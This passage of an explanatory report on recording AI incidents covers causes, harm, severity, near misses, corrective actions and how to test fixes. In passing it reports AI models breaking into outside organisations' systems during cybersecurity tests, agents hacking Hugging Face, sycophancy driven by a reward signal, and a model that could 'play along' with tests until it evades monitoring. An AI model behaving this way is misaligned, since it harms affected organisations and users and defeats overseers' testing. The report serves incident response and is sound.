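Across 108 such reconstructions, five current models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 per cent without it. This shows that the reported causes can often produce the harm, but not that they did so in the original incidents, especially as few reports name the model version involved. A failed reconstruction does not refute a report either. Of 51 reconstructions that did not reproduce the harm at first, 11 lacked a product detail that the original reports had left out.

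The researchers also controlled for the effect of adding text. When a warning about the hazard and its consequence reduced harm, they tested a neutral note of the same length, which left harm at 83 to 98 per cent in the cases they tested. Similarly, an investigator testing a line in a system prompt could run one test with the line deleted and another with it replaced by neutral text.

Even a well-run ablation can miss a cause if the test questions are too narrow. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, to limit how much the agent wrote. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of testing had revealed no problem. After users complained, the company removed lines from the prompt and measured the effects on a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 per cent drop in performance with the new instruction,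 and the company then withdrew it.

Removing one factor at a time can also mislead when there are several causes. In the invented reward example, a third signal favouring flattery by two points would put the flattering answer three points ahead. Removing any one of the three would still leave it ahead by one, so an investigator who tested each removal separately would wrongly conclude that none of them contributed. Wang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in 62 of the 208 harmful sessions they examined closely, where two or more different edits each at least halved the harm. Someone who stopped after the first successful edit would have recorded only one of the causes.

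### Why training causes often remain hypotheses

A developer can delete a line from a prompt in seconds, but removing a reward signal properly means retraining the model without it. An update with ten changes has 1,024 possible combinations of them, and no developer would train a model for each. Two training runs can also differ by chance. Developers therefore tend to rely on indirect evidence, which can still be persuasive.

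The best-documented example is a harmless one. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the reason by comparing first versions and then groups of users. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1's launch. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

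The personality's system prompt alone could have explained this, so OpenAI looked at training. It compared responses to the same tasks with and without the creature words, and found that the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score responses with the words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in responses written without the Nerdy prompt as in those written with it, which suggested that the habit had spread beyond the personality OpenAI was rewarding.

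OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and the new model had the habit too. A suspected training cause is worth recording early because waiting for proof may let the same fault into the next model.

The goblin evidence is much stronger than the evidence OpenAI published about sycophancy, partly because the word "goblin" is easy to count. Sycophancy is harder to measure because a kind answer and a flattering one can look alike. Ezell and colleagues write that scientists are still at an early stage in understanding how some training choices produce bad behaviour.

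### How sure a record should be

To decide whether a factor contributed to an accident, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) asks whether, without that factor, the accident, its consequences or another contributing factor would probably have been avoided, or the consequences would probably have been less serious. ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* requires a factor to pass a test for existence and a test for influence. For the leftover line, investigators would first establish that it was in the prompt during the three weeks, and then that it affected the answers.

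Incident reports should also define "probably". The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reports that the ATSB took it to mean a likelihood of at least 66 per cent, and that a coroner examining a 2005 plane crash in Queensland questioned this threshold for judgements about human behaviour. The coroner also thought issues of high and low relevance shouldn't need the same level of proof.

*Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* explains that the ATSB judges each factor by its link to the next one in the chain, whereas investigations into responsibility usually judge it by its link to the accident itself. Suppose that having nobody in charge of the prompt led to the leftover line, which led to the wrong answers, which led to the lost refunds. If each link is 70 per cent likely and independent of the others, every link passes the ATSB's test, but the chance that all three links are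 real is only 34 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), which is too low to assign blame. The ATSB chose its approach because it wants to prevent future accidents, and an AI incident record with the same aim could reasonably follow it.

The confidence marker should apply to each claim separately, because one incident can involve both firm and doubtful causes. Using Pittaras and McGregor's two labels, the published evidence on the 2025 cases might support these entries:

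| Claim | Published evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The April update made GPT-4o more sycophantic | The behaviour appeared with the update, and OpenAI went back to a more balanced version | Known |
| The new user feedback signal contributed | OpenAI's reasoning about how its signals interact | Potential |
| A changed prompt caused Grok's replies in May | Timing, xAI's statement, and the end of the behaviour within hours | Known, though the wording is not public |
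| The compiler fault affected Haiku 3.5 | Anthropic's confirmation and a program that triggers the fault | Known |
| The same fault affected Sonnet 4 | Anthropic suspected it but could not reproduce it | Potential |

Investigators may mean different things by "potential", so the entry should also list the tests they ran, the number of trials, the other explanations they considered and the evidence that would change their minds. The ATSB's investigators likewise weigh the evidence for and against each hypothesis. They also keep a separate category for other factors that increased risk, which would suit a weakness that the retailer found during its investigation but could not connect to the lost refunds.

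### The trouble with "root cause"

The 2025 incidents each had more than one cause, but many report forms have a field for the root cause, which suggests there is only one. A reward signal contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, if OpenAI is right, but so did the lack of a test for it and the decision to launch despite testers' doubts. Grok's prompt changed because somebody could bypass the review. Claude's compiler fault reached users after engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the root cause.

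The term "root cause" is still useful. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter from a handbook on accident reporting, distinguishes the causes of a particular incident from root causes, which threaten future safety. By that definition, the leftover line was a cause of the lost refunds, while the lack of any process for reviewing prompts would be a root cause, because another outdated line could be left in place next year. A record can list several root causes in this sense.

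Organisational causes can be contentious. At the Queensland inquest, lawyers for the Australian aviation regulator argued that the ATSB's emphasis on organisational influences made its findings unfair, but the coroner rejected the charge of bias. Companies may similarly object to recording a management decision beside a software fault, especially if they expect a lawsuit. But if the decision were left out, readers would find it harder to understand why OpenAI changed its launch process as well as its model.

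A report can also list too many conditions, because almost any condition can pass a "without this, it would not have happened" test, including the retailer's decision to have a chatbot at all. A sensible limit is to list only the factors someone could act on and to name who could do so. The retailer can delete the line, assign someone to review the prompt, and test the chatbot after each model update. The AI company can check how its new version handles outdated instructions.

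This rule can lead a report to put most of the blame on whatever is easiest to change. Even if the retailer can change only its prompt, it should list the new model version as a possible factor, name the AI company as the organisation able to test it, and leave the entry open until the company replies.

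## Recording harm, near misses and severity

An incident report has to record whom the incident harmed and how badly, even if investigators never determine the causes. It should also record near misses, since the same conditions could cause harm next time.

### Who suffered, and how

Thousands of people used Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, including images of minors. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) puts the peak rate at about 6,700 images an hour. The people harmed were those in the pictures, not the users who requested them. A form that records only the number of users affected, as the European Commission's does for high-risk systems, would miss them. The template from Sidhu and colleagues records the numbers of users and non-users separately.

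It also has checkboxes for physical, psychological, financial, environmental and reputational harm, and for discrimination and privacy violations. Reporters can tick several, and a report on the Grok images would need at least three.

As with the lost refunds, the harm can outlast the fault, because copies of the images may circulate for years after the developer switches off the generator. Sidhu and colleagues therefore want companies to record when signs of harm appeared, grew worse and ended, or to state that they can't date them. Gomez and colleagues divide reversibility into containing the harm, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state and restoring the state of society. Switching off the generator might regain control and restore the technical state without containing the harm.

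Gomez and colleagues also criticise existing severity scales for ignoring how vulnerable the affected people are. A chatbot that agrees with a delusion is far more dangerous to someone with psychosis than to a teenager who is testing it. Developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental health risk, but they do not use this information when they rate severity.

### One incident, two taxonomies

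CSET's AI Harm Framework is a method for deciding whether an AI harm occurred and what kind it was. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires four elements: an AI system, an entity such as a person or a place, harm or potential harm to that entity, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The last requirement excludes some accidents that involve AI. A driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 because staff had not applied the brakes after maintenance, so this was not an AI harm. A self-driving Uber's fatal collision with a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 was an AI harm, because the car's model was poor at recognising jaywalkers as pedestrians.

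The framework divides harm in two ways. It separates tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify, such as a broken arm or lost income, from intangible harm, such as distress or a violation of someone's rights, which usually cannot be observed directly. It also distinguishes a "harm event", in which harm definitely occurred, from a "harm issue", in which harm reasonably could have occurred but did not.

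Hoffmann and Frase separated tangible from intangible harm because people agree much more about tangible harm. In one of their cases, a camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others might say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. When CSET applied the framework to the AI Incident Database, it stopped separating events from issues for intangible harm, partly because the news reports rarely had enough detail. CSET classified nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then ended the work.

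The MIT domain taxonomy comes from a project that collected and sorted published lists of AI risks. It has seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity;
- privacy and security;
- misinformation;
- malicious actors and misuse;
- human-computer interaction;
- socioeconomic and environmental harms;
- AI system safety, failures and limitations.

These divide into 24 subdomains.

Both taxonomies have been applied to Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association offered to people seeking help. The association suspended Tessa in 2023 after users reported that it was promoting calorie deficits and weigh-ins, which *Preventing Another Tessa* (2025) calls incompatible with evidence-based care. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 545*, CSET answered "yes" for intangible harm of special interest. That category covers harmful content, unequal treatment, and damage to rights or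 democratic norms, and Tessa's diet advice most plausibly counts as harmful content. Software assigned the MIT label, "lack of capability or robustness", which is a subdomain of system failures.

So one label describes what people were exposed to, and the other describes what was wrong with the chatbot. Sidhu and colleagues describe MIT's domains as a way of sorting harms, but Mylius (2025) applied them to the whole database in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* and concluded that they sort risks, which fits the Tessa case better. The domains have no category for physical injury or financial loss. A chatbot that misquotes a return period could get the same label as Tessa, and an older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* put the overwhelming majority of system failures in that subdomain.

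Neither label shows whether anyone ate less and became ill, which would be a tangible harm event. An incident record can carry both labels, but it should also include the advice itself, the number of people who received it and any information about their health afterwards.

### Why security scores fit badly

Security teams commonly rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The score rises if an attacker could exploit the flaw easily, for example remotely and without a password. It also rises with the damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems. A flaw that causes no such damage scores 0, however easy it is to exploit. Tessa's advice did not leak, alter or block anything, so it would score 0.

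Exploitability is also the wrong thing to measure here. A flaw is less urgent if only a skilled attacker can reach it, but Tessa's users got the bad advice by asking the questions the chatbot was there to answer.

Scores for whole security incidents have a similar problem. *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* describes a US system that scores an incident in eight categories and takes a weighted average between 0 and 100. The categories include the type of actor, the location of the activity, the effect on functions and information, and how easily the victim can recover. Suppose, for simplicity, that all eight have equal weight. If a chatbot's advice led to a death, the incident would score 100 for recoverability and potential impact but 0 in the other six categories, because there was no intruder and no system failed. Its average would be 25. A break-in that scored 40 in every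 category would average 40 and rank above the death.

Some scores designed for AI have the same priorities. The *AI Security Severity Index (AISSI)*, from the security vendor PointGuard AI, gives business impact a weight of 25 per cent, and exploitability and dependence on suppliers 15 per cent each. Business impact means operational, financial, regulatory and reputational harm, so a user's illness would count there mainly through its effect on the company. This makes the index a poor measure of harm to the user, though it may suit a security team deciding which attack to deal with first.

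### Severity scales for AI

The simplest scale is the OECD's. Perset and Aranda distinguish incidents, serious incidents and disasters, and grade hazards in a similar way.

Mylius built a more detailed scale, with five levels in each of ten categories based on CSET's work. He does not treat a level 3 for financial loss as equal to a level 3 for physical harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now uses 13 categories, having added psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* is a related version in which "catastrophic" physical harm begins at a million deaths. If an incident could cause several types of harm, experts use the highest level that applies.

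Using the highest level avoids the averaging problem, but it can understate an incident that does moderate damage in many ways. Gomez and colleagues rated the Grok images and a set of cases of psychological harm from chatbots. Both reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, although regulators had treated them as severe. A record should therefore keep the rating for each category, even if triage also needs a single number.

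Severity ratings are unreliable. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers separately rated ten incidents in ten categories. Their agreement was 0.31 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This was a small test, but the reviewers had the same reports and instructions. Two companies with different evidence would probably agree even less, so a severity rating should come with the facts behind it.

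Measurable thresholds would help people rate severity consistently, because two people with the same data should agree on whether an incident meets each one. Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's rules for computer incidents at financial firms, whose thresholds include more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, and a cost above €100,000.

Other proposals concern AI systems that escape human control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) maps three severity classes to particular scenarios. It proposes automatic circuit breakers for accidents and gradually stronger measures against an AI system that acts as an adversary. NIST, NSA and CISA have left severity scores for control incidents to future work, but they suggest considering the actions the agent took and the effect on internal or external systems. They also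 want organisations' own scoring to cover near misses.

### Harm spread over millions of conversations

If a model gives dangerous medical advice in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and people have 5 million conversations with it a day, it gives dangerous advice in about 500 conversations a day, or 15,000 a month.

Hardly anyone at the company would notice. An employee who read 1,000 random conversations would have a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong (0.9999^1,000). If one recipient in a hundred complained, the support team would get five such complaints a day among thousands about other things. Each might lead to an accurate report of one person, one bad answer and no known injury, which would not look like an emergency.

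A classifier could search every conversation, but if it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones, staff would face about 50,000 false alarms a day. Carefully checking a large random sample would be more practical. If reviewers found 10 dangerous answers in 100,000 conversations, the best estimate would be 500 a day, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 240 to 920, and even 240 a day would justify an urgent response.

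To reveal the problem, the record has to cover the whole pattern, with these entries:

- the number of dangerous answers found, the number of conversations checked and how the company chose them;
- how often the reviewers or the classifier make mistakes;
- the total number of conversations a day, for each model version;
- the rate under the previous version;
- the number of different people who received the advice, and how many are known to have followed it.

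The previous rate shows whether something has changed. If the old version gave such advice in 1 of every 50,000 conversations, the update added about 400 dangerous answers a day.

Real cases of this kind are hard to interpret. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 estimate that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. Any group of hundreds of millions will include many people with these conditions, so the figure alone doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them. It would be more informative to know whether the share rose after a model update, or whether users got worse the longer they talked to the chatbot.

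The EU's financial rules also require firms to combine related incidents with the same root cause, and Gomez and colleagues propose something similar for AI. For harm that never stops, they recommend the method banks use for fraud, which is to agree on categories, measure continuously, and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. Otherwise the alarm would ring either all the time or never. But a company could come to accept 500 dangerous answers a day simply because the number is steady, so it should set a limit on the total as well as on the change.

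### Recording a near miss

Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a self-driving car that fails to see a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, the incident is neither, but the fault is still a harm issue. The car behaves the same way in all three cases, so a record of its behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish them.

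Aviation has long recorded such differences. International rules require investigations of near misses, and these investigations are not meant to assign blame. When an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration grades the incident by how close it came to a collision. Category A means a collision was narrowly avoided, and category C means there was ample time or distance to avoid one.

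An AI near miss may have no distance to measure, but investigators can record how much time was left and how many safeguards remained. Take the refund agent that sent a batch of payments to the wrong accounts before the bank stopped them. With some invented details, the entry might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What would have happened? | Forty refunds, worth $3,200, would have gone to strangers |
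| What stopped it? | The bank's software found that names and account numbers did not match |
| How close did it come? | Ten minutes before the transfer, with no safeguard left after the bank |
| Which safeguards failed? | The payment tool did not check names, and a clerk approved the batch without reading it |
| Was it luck? | Partly: the bank checks names only in batches of more than 30 payments |

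The record needs two severity ratings, one for the actual harm and one for the potential harm. Gomez and colleagues rated both for Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes. The researchers obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which work much like passwords. The actual harm rated 2 to 3 out of 5, but criminals with the same access could have caused harm rated 4 to 5.

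Potential harm is easy to exaggerate, since almost any mistake could end in catastrophe if enough else went wrong. A reasonable rule is to assume that whatever stopped the harm was absent and everything else stayed the same. For the refund agent, that gives a potential loss of $3,200.

People are most likely to skip the question about luck, because "the bank's check worked" sounds like a complete answer. If the agent had sent thirty payments instead of forty, the bank would have let them through.

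## Recording the corrective action and testing whether it worked

The retailer can't count on the bank to catch the next batch of wrong payments, so it has to change something itself. Quick changes usually leave the fault in the model, while slower ones can introduce new faults. The record therefore has to state exactly what changed and how the retailer knows that the change helped.

### The options

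*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early list of corrective actions for models that run on the developer's servers, where the developer still controls access. The developer can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, restrict its features, ban certain uses or shut it down.

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment from remediation, which fixes the underlying problem. If a model gives someone the design for a dangerous pathogen, closing that person's account is containment. Closing the account comes too late if the design is already circulating, but remediation could still prevent the next user from getting such a design.

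*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) takes up the same five options and calls for thresholds that trigger them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists more technical steps for developers, such as freezing fine-tuning or returning to a known-safe version, and separate steps for deployers, such as disabling an affected application. The responses used in practice appear to be narrower. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) reports that they are currently mainly guardrails and automated retraining, and that the field still needs a catalogue that matches each diagnosed cause to a suitable action.

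Public sources reveal little about which corrective actions work. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues classified the responses in 6,893 entries from the three main incident collections in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026). They warn that a reported response may be only a promise, and that their data do not show whether any response reduced harm. A company's own record can show whether the action was carried out and whether it reduced harm.

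### From fastest to slowest

Finding the cause can take weeks, so *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) recommends deciding before deployment what to do with a system in the meantime. The fastest option is to suspend access, which leaves the model unchanged. The law firm Bristows advises that the method for stopping an agent must work from outside it, for example by revoking its credentials, because an agent that is mishandling a conversation may also mishandle a message telling it to stop. People who depend on the system will need a fallback, such as human staff.

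The record should give the times of the decision and the agent's last action, since some payments may already be on their way. Agent Axiom's *Incident Response Playbook for Agent Systems*, a handbook for practitioners, warns against repeating an action whose outcome is unknown. Repeating a refund could pay the customer twice.

Removing a tool or permission is nearly as fast and disrupts the service less. The retailer could make the payment tool reject anything above $100. The model might still promise an angry customer $2,000 that never arrives, or pay it another way, such as through a tool that issues gift cards. The record should therefore list all the agent's permissions before and after the change.

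A new system prompt can take effect across the whole service within minutes. It doesn't change the model's weights, but it can affect unrelated answers, as Anthropic found when it told Claude Code to write less. The record should include the full text of the old and new prompts.

A filter blocks certain inputs or outputs, but the model still produces the wrong answer behind it, and a slightly different wording may get through. Filters can also block good answers. For example, one that catches "90 days" would suppress a correct reply about a 90-day mattress trial. Microsoft considers block lists necessary in an emergency but "a losing proposition as a permanent solution", because attackers adapt. The record should include how often the filter misses bad answers and how often it blocks good ones.

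Rolling back replaces the model with an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This restores the old version's faults and loses later improvements, possibly including security fixes. O'Brien and colleagues note that the developer may have to withdraw the earlier version too if it is unclear whether that version is safe. A rollback can also conceal a problem in the deployer's setup. If the AI company restored the old model and nobody deleted the retailer's leftover line, the chatbot would answer correctly until the next update. The record should include both versions, which customers moved back, and when.

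Fine-tuning trains the existing model a little further, often on examples of the desired behaviour. It changes the weights but may not remove the cause of the incident. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards responses that people prefer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that RLHF steers a model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing the capability. Fine-tuning can also make the model worse at other things, so the developer should test it on unrelated tasks before and after. The record should describe the training examples and give the fine-tuned model its own version number.

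Retraining repeats a larger part of the training with different data or rewards. It offers the best chance of removing a cause in training, if the developer has identified that cause correctly. It is also slow and expensive, and the new model may have new faults. The record should name the suspected cause and the change the developer made to remove it, so later investigators can check whether the developer was right.

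The last resort is to withdraw the model for good. The decision can be quick if few people depend on the model. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta removed its model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once many products rely on it. A withdrawn model still exists unless somebody destroys the weights. Investigators may need the weights to rerun the incident, so the record should include who holds them. If the developer published the weights, it cannot withdraw the copies other people have downloaded.

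### Who decided, and what they tried

Companies often try several actions, and some of them fail. The retailer's log for the chatbot might look like this:

| When | Action | Who decided | Applied to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 3 p.m. | Deleted the leftover line | Head of customer service | Website chatbot, new model version | Kept |
| Friday, 5 p.m. | Added a filter for "90 days" | Web developer | Website chatbot, new model version | Dropped on Monday, because it blocked correct answers about mattress trials |
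| Monday, 10 a.m. | Asked for the old model version | Head of customer service | Nothing | The AI company refused, because the old version lacked a security fix |
| Wednesday, 2 p.m. | Added an automatic comparison of answers with the returns policy | Head of customer service | Website chatbot, new model version | Kept |

Without the second row, someone might add the same filter next year, and complaints from that weekend about mattress trials might look like a separate incident.

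Sometimes software applies a restriction automatically, without a person deciding. O'Brien and colleagues think this makes sense when a failure spreads too fast for people to react. For any automatic restriction, the record should name the rule, the threshold that triggered it and the person who approved the rule. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* recommends introducing automatic responses gradually. The software would first suggest actions, then carry them out with human approval, and act alone only after its choices had proved correct.

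### How many clean runs are enough

If a behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each run, the chance that *n* independent runs all pass without it is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below *p*, a tester needs this chance to be no more than 5 per cent, which gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Rate to rule out | Runs needed, all without the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 149 |
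| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

For rare behaviours, the number of runs needed is close to 3 divided by *p*. The 95 per cent means that a model that still misbehaved in 1 of every 100 runs would pass all 299 runs less than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean the fix has a 95 per cent chance of being complete.

The tester should also choose a target well below the old rate. For the model that gave dangerous medical advice in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, or 500 times a day, 30,000 clean runs would make the developer fairly confident only that the rate had fallen. A model that still gave dangerous advice 400 times a day would have a 9 per cent chance of passing. Showing that the rate had fallen at least tenfold would take about 300,000 clean runs.

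If the behaviour appears once, the tester needs more runs for the same confidence. A test that allows one failure needs 473 runs to rule out a rate of 1 in 100. The tester has to choose the number of runs and the number of permitted failures in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good makes it easier for a bad model to pass. The record should include both numbers and any abandoned tests.

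Testers should also run the same test on the old version. If the retailer's chatbot gave the wrong return period in one conversation out of fifty, the old version should fail about six times in 299 runs. If it never fails, the test is probably missing whatever triggers the mistake, and a clean result for the repaired version is little evidence that the repair worked.

### Tests unlike real use

The formula assumes that test runs resemble real conversations. Suppose the chatbot gives the wrong period only when a customer mentions a gift. One conversation in ten is about a gift, and the chatbot gets a fifth of those wrong, so its overall error rate is 1 in 50. A test with no questions about gifts would find no errors, whether it had 149 runs or 149,000. Similarly, asking one question 299 times measures the error rate for that wording alone.

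It also matters how closely the test recreates the conditions of the incident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. TechSpot reports that this happened in six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. Ruling out that rate would take about 70,000 runs without a break-in. But the models could reach those organisations only because the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. If, for illustration, only 600 of the runs had such a connection, the rate among them would be 1 in 100. In that case, 299 runs that safely recreated the connection would be more informative than 70,000 runs without it.

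Anthropic also stated that the models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its released versions. A test of the released version would therefore not show whether the same break-ins could happen again in the company's own evaluations. The record should list which safeguards were on during the incident and which during the test of the fix.

A capable model might also recognise that it is being tested. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that a deceptive AI system could "play along" until it could evade monitoring. Repeating the same test would not help, because the model would pass every time.

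Real conversations avoid most of these problems, so the record should include how long staff monitored them after the repair and how many answers they checked. If one answer in fifty was wrong, the 300 wrong answers imply about 15,000 conversations about returns in three weeks, or roughly 700 a day. If staff checked a full day's conversations and found no mistakes, they could rule out an error rate of about 1 in 230 or higher. But any mistake they found would already have reached a customer, so dangerous behaviour needs other tests before a watch period.

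### Whether a fix only hides the fault

A model can stop showing a reported behaviour while the cause remains. Popchanovska and colleagues cite studies arguing that RLHF may hide problematic behaviour instead of eliminating it, which gives a "false sense of safety". Penalising a model's written reasoning about cheating carries a similar risk. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki acknowledged this risk and said the company had designed its training to reduce it.

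Ordinary software can have this problem too, as with the workaround that hid the compiler fault in Claude's servers.

The objection is strongest when a developer fine-tunes a model on examples close to the incident and then tests it on similar ones. It is weaker for changes outside the model. Deleting the leftover line removed one of the causes, and a $100 limit in the payment tool works regardless of the model's behavior. The studies show that training can hide a fault, but there is little evidence on how often repairs after real incidents do so. Even a repair that only hides a fault may be worth having if it prevents harm while the developer looks for the cause.

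Investigators can check in two ways whether a fix has removed the fault or only hidden it. If the fix is a filter or a new instruction, they can switch it off in a test environment and rerun the incident. If the behaviour returns at its old rate, the model still has the fault, and users are safe only while the fix stays in place. Fine-tuning can't be switched off like this, so investigators need to test the model with questions that share the suspected cause but look different. For example, if the AI company has trained its model not to repeat outdated return periods, investigators could ask about expired discount codes or last summer's opening hours. They should record separately whether the harm has stopped and whether the cause is gone.

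### Keeping the incident as a test

The retailer should save the questions that exposed the mistake and ask them again whenever the model, the system prompt or a tool changes. Software engineers call this a regression test. Agent Axiom's handbook recommends turning the review of an incident into a test that the next release has to pass. The retailer may not know when the model changes, since the AI company replaced it on a Monday without any action by the retailer. The retailer would need advance notice of updates or a test that runs every day.

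The test should check whether each reply is correct under the current policy. A rule that fails every reply containing "90 days" would reject correct replies next winter, when the longer holiday period returns. The number of runs also matters. The people who write the test should withhold some questions from the engineers who fine-tune the model. Otherwise the model may learn the answers to the test questions without getting better at similar ones.

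### Other models and other customers

Models that share training data or reward signals can share faults, as the goblin habit in OpenAI's models showed. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, so correcting one of them would have left the other two unchanged. The record should list every related model, whether it was tested, and the number of runs if it was.

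A repaired model doesn't help customers who still use the old version. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to first contact customers whose services affect people's safety, such as mental health apps. A public announcement and an email may be enough for individual subscribers. The notice should state which versions are affected, what triggers the behaviour, what customers can do immediately and which version contains the fix. Afterwards, the developer should record how many customers have switched. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to have procedures for responding to incidents.

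Sometimes a partner has to make the change. The break-ins took place in environments run by other companies, so Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. The developer's record should show which partners have agreed and whether anyone has checked that they follow the practices.

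### Restarting a halted agent

The "recover" stage in the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA has one practice, which is to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work. The agencies also ask organisations to write down in advance how they will respond to particular scenarios. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies want senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks.

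Containing a model and changing its behaviour are different reasons for restarting work after an incident. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many other workloads stayed on hold until the company had moved them to upgraded environments. OpenAI's new rules require staff to pause a run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. These conditions concern the agents' surroundings, and would apply even if the agents were as inclined to break in as before. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic changed its training as well as its security.

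The record should also include the extra computing that stronger containment requires. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the increase at 20 per cent during development.

For the refund agent, the retailer could set these conditions:

- The payment tool itself enforces the $100 limit and checks that names match account numbers.
- Staff have traced every payment in the faulty batch.
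- The agent has completed 299 varied refunds in a copy of the payment system without an error.
- A named person can suspend the agent and has practised doing so.
- In the first week, the agent handles only one refund in ten, and any payment to a wrong account halts it again.

The person who approves the restart should preferably not be someone who loses money while the agent is off. O'Brien and colleagues point to the COVID-19 vaccine trials, several of which paused after participants fell ill. An independent safety board investigates and can recommend restarting, staying stopped, or restarting slowly with more testing. Regulators then review the recommendation. AstraZeneca needed approval in five countries to continue one of its trials. That much review would be excessive for a shop's refund agent, but outside review makes more sense for an agent that has broken into another company's servers.

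Contracts can create pressure to restart too early. If the AI company has promised its customers that a model will be available 99.9 per cent of the time, every day of suspension may cost it money. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend exceptions for dangerous faults. The retailer will face similar pressure in December, when refund requests pile up and the agent has passed only 200 of its 299 tests. If somebody switches the agent back on early, the record should say who waived the condition and why.

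## What public incident databases record

Most of what outsiders can read about AI incidents is in four public collections: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC repository, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and the MIT AI Incident Tracker. The first three gather cases, largely from the press, and the MIT tracker sorts the AIID's cases into categories. Outsiders rarely learn details such as who waived a test or how many test runs a repaired model passed.

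### Entries written by editors

Suppose a local newspaper reports that forty of the retailer's customers lost their refunds. Anyone can submit the article to the AIID. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, an editor first stores the article as a "report", with its author, date, web address and full text, and checks whether the database already covers the event. If it doesn't, the editor creates an incident with a number, title, date and description. Other fields name the alleged developer and deployer, the people harmed and the systems involved.

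If a customer sues a retailer a year after an incident, the AI Incident Database adds news of the lawsuit as another report under the same incident number. It lists 12 reports under Incident 1604, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

The guide has no standard field for contributing factors. An editor can mention a cause in the description, but descriptions are short and must leave out technical claims that the sources don't establish. If an entry is based on a newspaper article and the reporter didn't know about a model update, the entry won't include it.

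The description can also include corrective action, or editors can attach a document as an "incident response". AI Incident Database editors gave that label to an account of how a group called The BL had used Facebook to manipulate people. They noted that the account covered containment in detail but not how to prevent a repeat.

Contributors found some of the database's earliest entries through Google searches, reading promising links from the first three pages of results. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new incidents between May and July 2026, the highest numbered 1618, compared with 108 in the three months to January. Incident numbers have since reached at least 1803, though they can exceed the true total because editors retire duplicates. New entries can also describe old events. Those added between May and July included a scam dated January 2020 as well as a robotaxi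 fire from July 2026.

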